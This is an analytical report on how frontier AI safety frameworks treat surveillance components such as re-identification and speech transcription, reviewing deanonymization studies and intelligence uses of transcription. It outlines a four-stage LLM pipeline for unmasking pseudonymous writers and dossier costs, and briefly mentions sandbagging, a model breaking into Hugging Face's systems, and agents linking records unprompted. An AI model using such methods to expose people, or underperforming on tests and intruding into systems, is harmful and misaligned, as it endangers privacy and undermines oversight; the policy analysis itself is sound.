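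2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, the actor in question could not cause the same harm as widely or as cheaply using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it after the event.

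For each Tracked Category, OpenAI writes a threat model describing how the harm would come about, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group must approve it. The company then sets two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them even during development. Automated tests screen every model the policy covers, and the Safety Advisory Group can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

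Three categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would handle them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. A well-known capability, even one that was previously tracked, can therefore still fall below the severity threshold.

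OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to designate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. The announced changes cover stronger models and safeguards during training but do not add to the list of harms.

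### Three components against five criteria

The framework does not name re-identification, speech transcription or geolocation. The table applies the five criteria to each, and the verdicts are the author's interpretation, not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | Re-identification (author's reading) | Speech transcription (author's reading) | Geolocation (author's reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, if a state uses it to find members of a persecuted group | Partly: the path exists, but specialized software may be enough | Doubtful: it usually exposes one person at a time |
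| Measurable | Partly: tests can score accuracy but not the resulting harm | Partly, for the same reason | Partly, for the same reason |
| Severe | Usually no | Usually no | No, except in rare cases |
| Net new | Yes, on scale and cost | Yes, on scale and cost, against a 2021 baseline | Yes, on cost and on who can do it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often: nobody can make an exposed name secret again | Sometimes: a service can stop listening but cannot undo a killing | Sometimes: a victim may be able to move |

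OpenAI's "net new" criterion can include old abilities that have become cheaper, because its wording counts scale, cost and the kind of actor as part of the outcome. A stricter version without these factors would exclude cheap GPS tracking. The US National Security Agency had speech recognition by 2013, so its own use of transcription is not new, but transcribing a whole country's calls on a small state's budget could be.

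Whether transcription counts as new depends on the baseline. OpenAI released its transcription model Whisper in 2022, so if the baseline stays at 2021, the company can still count what cheap transcription makes possible as new. If "existing tools" means whatever exists today, the baseline includes free transcription software, and transcription stops being new because it has spread. OpenAI's criterion gives 2021 only as an example, but the company uses the same year in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which suggests a fixed baseline.

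The severity threshold is much harder to meet. A hypothetical fraud that costs each victim $1,000 would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion in damage. If a hypothetical security service used transcripts to arrest 1,000 critics a year and gravely injured one in ten, it would take 20 years to injure 2,000 people. The framework sets no period for adding up injuries, so the second case might eventually qualify, but a company thinking about disasters is unlikely to count it.

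On a plain reading, the definition also leaves out imprisonment, blacklisting and the loss of private conversation, because it covers only death, grave injury and economic damage. If millions of people stopped criticizing their government on the phone because they knew software was listening, the harm would count as close to zero under this definition.

Some harms would still easily meet the severity threshold, such as a regime matching records to find members of a minority and then killing thousands of them. OpenAI could reply that soldiers killed the victims and that much of the information used to find them came from a census. The same problem of dividing blame arises in any long chain of harm. A threat model would have to show that frontier AI made the difference, and nobody can do that without figures for the other steps.

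### Components inside a tracked danger

OpenAI pays close attention to components once a harm is on its list. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include mundane tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work and ordering materials online. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations," which fairly describes an enabling component. OpenAI can therefore analyze a chain of ordinary steps, but it does so only when the chain ends in a listed catastrophe.

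A second tier, Research Categories, covers capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could "cause or contribute to severe harm." Some are included because they could undermine the safeguards against a tracked danger, although they pose no direct risk. One is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a safety test. This is a useful precedent because OpenAI has accepted that a capability can deserve study for what it does in combination with others. But the final harm must meet the same severity threshold, and none of the five Research Categories concerns surveillance.

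Cost also matters less after a category has been chosen. OpenAI's testers use a model's most capable settings and the best supporting software to find out the most an attacker could get from it. This is the right way to look for a rare catastrophe, but it doesn't measure how cheaply a weaker model could do the job. If a model fell below the High threshold, a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it) ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless its abilities seem to have increased significantly. So if distillation only made a task 50 times cheaper, that would ordinarily require no new measures.

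### Lower bars and a similar list

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets laws in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold. It includes risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. That dollar figure is at most 1/200 of the older framework's "hundreds of billions." The phrase "materially contribute" also suits components better than a requirement that AI cause the harm alone. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

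The "single incident" requirement cancels much of the effect of the lower thresholds. If stalkers used a geolocation tool to find and murder 60 people in 60 unrelated cases, the tool would have contributed to more than 50 deaths, but no incident would qualify because each had only one victim, whereas a bomb that killed 51 people would qualify. Component capabilities tend to do harm in many small cases because their main effect is to make each case easier to carry out. OpenAI's definition "includes" incidents above the threshold and does not expressly rule out others, so the company has some room to consider many small harms together.

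It currently covers only the four dangers in the EU's code of practice, and one of them, harmful manipulation, has no settled thresholds. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing before it. That argument applies at least as well to surveillance, where the danger depends on the customer. It supports monitoring how people use transcription, but it doesn't justify leaving transcription off the list of concerns.

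Anthropic's threshold for severity is less numerical but no lower. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, covers "catastrophic risk," such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." It has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it considers other risks important and addresses them through its usage policy and its research on AI's societal effects. The misuse reports that exposed the Malian interception platform show that work outside a framework can find enabling components, but such findings do not trigger the framework's thresholds.

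Anthropic's automated research threshold is met if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs," which it defines as within a factor of five. Its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on the systems and what access they give them. Developers can therefore include cost and use in their thresholds, as Anthropic has for dangers it regards as catastrophic.

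Google DeepMind has begun to track some less severe risks. Its framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in "certain domains," to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner." This is an improvement because it lowers the severity threshold in those domains. But the announcement does not mention surveillance, re-identification or privacy, and a lower threshold within existing domains does not cover harms outside them.

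### The European code's two routes

As written, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of risks. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to treat four specified risks as systemic, the same four that OpenAI's newer document covers. Signatories must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks, starting from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to privacy and the protection of personal data, so all three components could be considered in this process.

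A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses and people who build on or use the model. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Requiring a risk to be "specific" to advanced capabilities acts as a novelty test, which can exclude an ability just as more people become able to misuse it. Suppose that only the best model can transcribe a certain dialect over a bad phone line, and that three security services can afford it. The risk is arguably specific to an advanced capability. Three years later, a small, free model does the same job, and 60 services use it. The risk no longer depends on the most advanced models, so a developer could reasonably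 conclude that it is not systemic.

The duties in the safety chapter apply only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The small model could be said to have a high-impact capability because it "matches" the best ones at transcription, but it would probably still fall outside this group. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, far more than a small transcription program needs. The Commission can designate other models, but only if it finds them comparably capable or influential as general-purpose models, and good transcription alone would hardly show that.

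The code's list of risk sources can be read as covering a combined operation more easily than its individual components. A company must consider a model's capabilities, such as using tools and handling several kinds of media, and the conditions of its use. These conditions include access to tools, the number of users, and scalability, for which the code gives high-volume data processing as an example. An advanced model that could transcribe calls, match voices to records, infer political opinions and write the dossiers would involve several of these sources at once. A developer could plausibly call the combined risk specific to advanced models, even if cheap software could do each step separately. This reading fits the concern that Dario Amodei raised about combining innocuous records.

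The second route does not seem to have widened OpenAI's list. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires, and it lists no category beyond the specified four. OpenAI may have considered privacy and rejected it in the fuller version that it must give the EU's AI Office, but the public summary gives no reasons for leaving privacy out.

In March 2025, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the code's third draft made assessing many risks to fundamental rights optional. The objection was strong because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The final code partly addresses it by requiring companies to consider such risks when they compile their lists. But companies still decide which risks qualify, and one that reads "specific to high-impact capabilities" narrowly can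 consider privacy in good faith and exclude it every time.

### Twelve frameworks scored

Short lists are common beyond a few companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 percent, so many of the gaps reflect choices rather than a lack of known methods.

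Nine companies scored 0 percent for finding unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10 percent, which SaferAI gives for barely acknowledging a subject. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated that attacks by testers might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks." OpenAI had gone further in 2023, when the first version of its framework set up a workstream to find and add new categories of risk and described the existing ones as "almost certainly not exhaustive."

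Meta did better on updating its list after release, with SaferAI scoring it 75 percent for feeding new risks back into its assessments. But Meta's process starts only once a model makes a whole attack possible from start to finish, and an enabling component performs just one step. SaferAI warns that this threshold could miss harmful capabilities at lower levels.

Re-identification and transcription are already known risks, so a better search for unknown risks would not necessarily include them. For known abilities, the score for explaining exclusions is more informative, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got more than 10 percent on it. Even OpenAI and Meta, which publish criteria, do not explain why particular excluded categories fail to meet them. Cohere had a low total score, but it openly said that it rejected radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it found the studies of their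 likelihood methodologically immature, which gives readers a reason they can dispute.

These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and a company may look for new risks without promising to, or break the promises it makes. SaferAI acknowledges that scoring involved judgment, and it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Google DeepMind's does not reflect the levels it added in April 2026. But a framework is meant to state in advance what a company will do, so the fact that nearly every company scored zero for finding new risks still helps show what outsiders can hold companies to.

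### The case for a short list

The arguments for a high threshold are serious. OpenAI chose one so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude." That attention is expensive, and the company estimates that its new monitoring of powerful models in training and testing adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Skilled testers are also scarce, and few executives can study a hundred capability reports before each release. If a developer listed transcription, translation, search and mapping alongside pandemics, staff might treat every item as a formality.

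Narrow thresholds can also produce quick action. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. By August 18, OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A written definition, agreed in advance, helped prompt these steps, as did a recent incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

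A comparable trigger for transcription is hard to write. A fall in the word error rate from 8 to 4 percent might transform one security service's work, make no difference to another's, and help many deaf people. No sensible developer would stop training a model because of it. Any threshold strict enough to protect dissidents would probably also block dictation, and a security service that wanted transcripts could use a free program instead. Severity is therefore a defensible filter for decisions about whether to release or halt a model.

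However, the triggers are less firm than this argument assumes, and keeping the list short does not guarantee that it will be binding. According to SaferAI, most of the 12 frameworks use discretionary wording about pausing, such as "may consider." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, arguing chiefly that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace.

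The argument that effort is scarce also assumes that every item needs the same treatment. OpenAI's Research Categories show that a company can study a capability without applying the full set of safeguards. Rerunning a transcription test and publishing its cost would take far less than 20 percent of anyone's computing budget. The case for a high bar is therefore much stronger for emergency measures than for measuring capabilities, but frameworks that use one list for both rely on the need to limit emergency measures to justify limiting measurement too.

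Defenders of narrow scope can also point out that other laws cover these harms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data, including data they link back to a person. The AI Act itself bans scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and puts strict duties on many police uses of AI. Unlike capability thresholds, rules about use can forbid a secret dossier without forbidding the software a hospital uses for its notes.

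This argument is persuasive for a European data broker, which has an address, assets and a regulator, but much less so for the people most likely to use these components to do serious harm. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and the GDPR does not apply to national security work or purely personal activities. Neither law applies to Mali's intelligence service. A stalker who works out where a photograph was taken may be committing a crime, but the police will usually learn of it only after he has found the victim. Privacy law also punishes particular violations and does not require anyone to measure how little a million more would cost to commit.

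## Re-identification: linking records, images and writing to a person

Privacy researchers have worried about re-identification since the 1990s, but OpenAI's safety framework does not name it. It takes three main forms, each with different starting material and results.

| Form | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linking records | A record without a name, and a second set of data about some of the same people | The likeliest matching record, or no match |
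| Matching across cameras | An image of somebody, and images from other cameras | Images ranked by how likely they are to show the same person |
| Linking writing | Posts or interviews without a real name, and either candidate profiles or access to the web | An account or a name, or no match |

The annual number of papers on matching people across cameras roughly quadrupled from 2015 to 2019. A program can do this without a clear view of the face by comparing clothing and build, so it may follow a traveler through a railway station but lose her when she changes her coat. The police need another step, such as face recognition or a ticket purchase record, to learn her name. Researchers usually score these programs by how often the top-ranked image shows the right person, in tests where that person always appears in the collection being searched. Real searches are often for someone no other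 camera has seen, and then every match is false.

### From hospital records to film ratings

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees. It removed the names but kept the birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the medical record of the governor, William Weld. Six people on the list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only he lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney later estimated that the combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code is unique for 87 percent of Americans. In 2002 she proposed a standard, k-anonymity, which requires every record in a release to match at least k − 1 others on the traits an outsider could know.

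Sweeney's method needed fields that matched exactly. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that approximate matches on many small facts work too. Netflix had published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The researchers compared a few ratings known to come from one person with every record in the release. In simplified form, their score was

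score = sum of 1/log(nₘ) over every film m on which the two records roughly agree

where nₘ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, because sharing an obscure taste is better evidence. The program named the top record only if its score stood well clear of the runner-up's. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to single out 99 percent of subscribers if the dates were accurate to within two weeks. Netflix canceled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

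Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether general-purpose AI agents could repeat the 2008 attack without a specially designed formula. They gave the agents 1,000 Netflix records and a few blurred ratings from one subscriber, and told them in plain language to find the match. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method all succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found 79 percent of the subscribers, and one running Claude 4.5 found 53 percent.

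The paper's abstract compares the 79 percent with 56 percent for the old method, but that version of the method allowed date errors of only 14 days, and the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21. The fairer comparison is with a version that allowed 21 days, which found 60 percent. The gain in accuracy was real but depended on the model. The larger change is in who can carry out the attack, because Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent and tune a method, whereas the agents needed only a description of the task.

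### Linking pseudonymous writing

Most of what people reveal about themselves online is prose, which a formula for film ratings cannot use. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used large language models (LLMs) to identify people from such text. They tested two settings, one in which an agent could search the whole web and one in which the attacker already held two databases of profiles.

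In the open-web setting, the agent read a pseudonymous profile or conversation, searched for evidence, and either named a person or abstained. One test used interviews with scientists about how they used AI, which Anthropic had published without names. The agent identified 9 of 125 people, taking minutes per person on a task that the team says would take a human investigator hours. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a post about the study, Lermen cautions that the team had to check these identifications by hand because no answer key exists.

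The team also tested the agent on Reddit users whose identities it knew, after removing names and other direct identifiers from their posts. Among 25 people who posted about academic life, the agent got 13 right and 5 wrong and abstained on 7, a precision of 72 percent and a recall of 52 percent. Among 36 who had asked for career advice, it got 9 right and 1 wrong and abstained on the rest. The samples are tiny, but it makes sense that the agent identified a smaller share of the second group, because many of the career posts were about software engineering in general, while few people share an academic's research topic.

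In the two-database setting, the attacker wants to know which profiles in one database belong to people in the other. The published method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each person's writing into identifying details, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software represents each profile as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and shortlists the candidates closest to the target.
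3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the likeliest one or abstains.
4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how trustworthy each match is, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

For the main test, the researchers found 987 LinkedIn profiles that their owners had linked to from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed direct identifiers from the forum accounts and looked for each person among about 89,000 LinkedIn profiles. As a classical baseline, they adapted the Netflix method to 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows the share of people each method matched correctly when the attacker set the confidence threshold high enough to reach a given precision.

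| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and check with a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the full method would correctly match about 445 of the 987 people and name the wrong account for four or five. (Elsewhere the paper gives a recall of 33 percent, not 45, for the same number of candidates and the same precision, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

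In two further tests, the researchers split each Reddit user's activity into two artificial profiles. In the first, they tried to match 9,781 people's posts in a general film forum to their posts in smaller ones, mainly using the films discussed. Recall at 90 percent precision was 8.5 percent overall, but it rose from 3.1 percent for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned at least ten. In the second, they left a one-year gap between each user's older and newer comments. The full method matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99 percent precision from a pool of 10,000 candidates, while the baseline matched almost nobody.

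That baseline makes the advance look larger than it was, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings. Stylometry, which identifies authors by how they write, is a fairer comparison. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and other colleagues matched blog posts to authors among 100,000 candidates and got more than 20 percent right. When the program could abstain, its precision rose above 80 percent and its recall fell by about half. The 2026 method is probably a considerable improvement, because linking a forum account to a résumé is harder than matching a post to the rest of the same blog, but stylometry could already identify some authors from their prose before language models.

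The researchers acknowledge that their results may overstate real-world success. People who openly link two accounts may reveal more about themselves, even with the links removed, than people who are trying to hide. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. Extra reasoning effort raised recall at 99 percent precision from 36 to 45 percent in the LinkedIn test, which suggests that memorization alone does not explain the results.

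### Why checking matters more than searching

Suppose that a security service searches 100,000 people for the author of one anonymous post, and that its software wrongly matches an innocent person only 0.01 percent of the time. It will still flag about ten innocent people (99,999 × 0.0001). Even if it always finds the real author, only one in eleven matches is right, a precision of about 9 percent. In general,

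precision ≈ r / (r + (N − 1) × f)

where r is the chance of finding the true match, N is the number of candidates and f is the false-match rate. The table shows two ways of improving such a system, with invented figures.

| System | Chance of finding the author | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 80% | 10 | 7% |
| First search that never misses the author | 100% | 10 | 9% |
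| Original search, plus a check that rejects 99% of wrong matches and 10% of right ones | 72% | 0.1 | 88% |

Carefully checking the people on the shortlist makes the system slightly more likely to miss the author, but it narrows the list of suspects to a probable identification. The first search could achieve the same precision if it made about one-hundredth as many false matches, but it has to compare the target with everybody, so each comparison must be very cheap. If a careful comparison costs one cent, comparing the target with all 100,000 people costs $1,000, while checking the eleven or so on the shortlist costs about 11 cents.

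The LinkedIn results fit this arithmetic when the attacker needs to be nearly certain. At 99 percent precision, adding the language model's check raised recall tenfold. At 90 percent precision, it only doubled recall, and the new search method accounts for about half of the total gain over the baseline. In the Reddit test with the one-year gap, the search already put the right profile among its top 15 for about 80 percent of users, so a perfect search could have raised the maximum possible recall by only a quarter. But a secret police force that doesn't mind questioning ten innocent people may be content with the search alone, so the check matters most to attackers who need to avoid false matches.

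Every target in these tests had a match somewhere in the pool. In practice, most people on one website may have no account on the other, and the team extended the precision formula to cover this:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, T is the share of those targets that the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of targets without a match for whom the system names somebody anyway. The researchers report that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, simpler versions of their method find about 9 percent of the targets who have one, at 90 percent precision.

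The test was too small to give this result much support. At that rarity, 90 percent precision requires F to be about one in a million, but the team tested only 5,000 targets that had no match. One false match among them would have put F at 200 times that level, so the system must have made none at the strictest setting. Zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, which would put precision at about 1.5 percent. The team also projected 35 to 45 percent recall at 90 percent precision for a pool of a million candidates. These projections are rough, as the researchers say, because they extend a trend measured on at most 89,000 candidates.

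### Three ordinary abilities

Re-identification used to be limited by the time an investigator needed to read. In this attack, summarizing turned posts into profiles that software could compare, and search reduced tens of thousands of candidates to a shortlist. Automated comparison then replaced the hours an investigator would have spent deciding whether two profiles belonged to the same person. The researchers doubt that AI companies could reliably detect the attack, because each request looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

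An AI agent can identify someone even when the user does not intend it to. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, InferLink, in which an agent receives two small tables with exactly one person in common. When they asked only for a harmless analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's records in 77 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 percent. When they asked the agents to find a match, the rates rose to 92 and 85 percent. Each table had only ten rows, so these figures do not predict success on a real database. But they show that two leading models can differ sixfold in how often they link records without being asked, a difference that a general ability score would not reveal.

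### Replications and a price per person

Three teams have re-identified scientists in the Anthropic interviews. Tianshi Li reported the first cases in January 2026, identifying 6 of 24 scientists. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six, but could not tell whether they were the same people. Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million because the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring in them, so the agent's success rate of one in four is not an estimate for ordinary users. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from the researchers' own group.

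*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether language models could pick a scientific paper's author from five plausible experts, given its title and abstract. The models were right 42 percent of the time and human researchers 11 percent, which the study describes as a nearly fourfold improvement. If the true author was always among the five, random guessing would score 20 percent, so the human score is an odd baseline and the models did about twice as well as chance.

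Re-identification is not always easy. In 2024, Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best language models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia pages. Careful editing by people who know which details identify someone may still protect many documents, but people rarely edit forum posts that way.

The most useful new figures, on cost, come from *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, released December 1, 2026). The paper's agent starts with a known person and compiles a dossier from sources anyone can query online. This task is broader than re-identification, but it includes linking anonymous accounts to the person. On intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, the agent matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

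SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press, describes a comparison between an AI agent and three private investigators. The investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, correctly answered 55 percent of 88 questions about seven volunteers, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78 percent when the researchers let it spend $70. The investigators were at a disadvantage because they could use their usual databases and AI tools but could not interview witnesses or visit places. Seven volunteers are too few to estimate the cost ratio precisely.

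The researchers also produced full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. At that price, dossiers on a million people would cost $100 million, less than half what US agents would spend to follow a million cars by GPS for four weeks. The study gives the cost and accuracy figures that Amodei's warning lacked, but for public information, not the commercial records that worried him most.

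Of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers and completed a questionnaire, 27 percent thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. One dossier exposed an affair by reconstructing two overlapping relationships. But almost 97 percent of the readers found at least one mistake. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3 percent of the statements were false and another 2 percent were unclear. In one case, the agent mistook the Facebook page of a volunteer's cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words, so even with an error rate of 3 percent, one could easily contain a damaging falsehood.

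### Defenses and documented uses

Lermen recommends that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make searching a whole population more expensive, but they would hardly slow someone who needs only a few dozen pages about one person. Sweeney's k-anonymity does little to protect prose, because any detail in a post may identify the writer.

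AI companies could instruct their models not to link records to people. Ko and colleagues tested such an instruction on InferLink. When a user named a target, it cut Claude 4.5's success at linking from 98 to 3 percent and GPT-5's from 85 to 2 percent. GPT-5's score for completing the assigned task fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, but Claude's fell from 0.99 to 0.45. On harmless analyses, the instruction lowered every model's score by ten points or less, which seems acceptable for a default setting. But anyone who runs an open model can leave the instruction out, and an attacker can divide the work into requests that never mention identity.

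The clearest documented use in 2026 is the Malian interception platform, which links recordings and records without needing to identify anyone by their writing. The studies of pseudonymous writing are experiments, and none documents a government or criminal using the method. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because victims seldom learn how the police found them. Similar abilities are reaching consumers. SecurityLab reported in October that an AI agent from Meta links accounts, old usernames and public data faster than a person searching by hand.

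### What monitors missed, and when

Monitors knew about record linkage. Sweeney's work dates from the 1990s, and one of the two methods that US health privacy rules allow for anonymizing records requires removing full birth dates and at least the last two digits of ZIP codes. But people kept citing old tests instead of repeating them. The Netflix attack showed in 2008 what two specialists could do with a purpose-built formula, and Ko and colleagues did not rerun it until 18 years later. The 2008 result understated the risk once a general-purpose agent could do the same from a short instruction.

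There were plenty of measurements of how well software can follow a person from one camera to the next, since computer vision researchers compete on benchmarks for this task and CSET was tracking the field by 2021. But no threshold in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind policies discussed above depends on this ability.

With pseudonymous writing, by contrast, researchers noticed the danger but seldom measured it. The stylometry paper was a clear warning in 2012, and in 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location and gender from unstructured text. Yet Mireshghallah and Li's survey of privacy research up to 2025 found hardly any work on models that gather scattered facts about a person. Measurements arrived in a rush in 2026, when ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published Ko and colleagues' paper. The February study drew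 press coverage such as CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, in which one of its researchers said he was "very worried." Once there were striking results, they reached a prestigious conference and the press, which suggests that the difficulty lay in getting the first good measurements.

These results could become outdated, as the Netflix test did. The February study used models that their makers have since replaced, and outsiders cannot easily rerun it because the team withheld its code and data to avoid helping attackers. The December team also kept its agent private. Ko and colleagues released the code for InferLink, which uses invented customers and employees, so anyone can test each new model without exposing a real person. But its ten-row tables are far too small to show how models would perform with 100,000 candidates.

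## Speech transcription: making recorded talk searchable

The studies that linked pseudonymous writing to real people were experiments, but spy agencies have run speech software on real phone calls for more than twenty years. In 2004, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave its analysts a tool for searching intercepted calls by keyword, as The Intercept reported from files Edward Snowden leaked. American jails and the Israeli army now use similar software.

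### From a recording to a search result

To turn a recording into text, a program divides the audio into short slices and finds the words that best match the sounds. It also considers how likely each word is to follow the ones before it, so it will write "recognize speech" and not "wreck a nice beach." Other software then lists every word with the recordings and times at which it occurs, like the index of a book.

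An analyst can search that index for a word and jump to the moment when somebody said it. She can also give the program a list of words, and it alerts her when one comes up in a new call. The NSA's 2004 tool, code-named RHINEHART, did both, and let analysts search months of old calls. Large language models can now also summarize a call or answer a question about thousands of calls.

### How good a transcript has to be

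The word error rate is the number of wrong, dropped and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says "meet me at the airport on Friday morning with cash," and the program writes "meat me the airport on fried day morning cash." The program got two words wrong ("meat" and "fried"), dropped two ("at" and "with") and added one ("day"). That is five errors in ten spoken words, or an error rate of 50 percent. The transcript would be useless as a court record, but a search for "airport" or "cash" would still find the call. A search for "Friday" would miss it.

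SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), a secret British intelligence document from the Snowden files, compares three commercial speech-to-text programs on intercepted calls, mostly by people with Northern Irish accents. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Program | Word error rate | Spoken words it got right | Words it added, as a share of words spoken |
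|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| IBM | 76% | 42% | 18% |
| SAIL | 101% | 20% | 21% |

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, got useful results from a transcription program with an error rate above 100 percent, which is possible because a program can add words that nobody said. The agency wanted to find phone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug smugglers, so it adjusted the program to treat strings of digits as more likely. The program then detected phone numbers "with high reliability," even though it garbled most of the conversation around them.

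Repetition also makes a name easier to find. If a program has a 45 percent chance of transcribing a name correctly each time, and a caller says the name five times, the program will get it right at least once in 95 percent of such calls (1 − 0.55⁵). This assumes independent errors, which is optimistic, since a program may get a name wrong every time if the name wasn't in its training data.

The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group, however, expected less short-term benefit from transcription than from software that separates or identifies speakers. GCHQ's unadjusted transcripts were too inaccurate to have any value, and its analysts were reluctant to suggest search terms. At these error rates, searching worked for a few narrow jobs.

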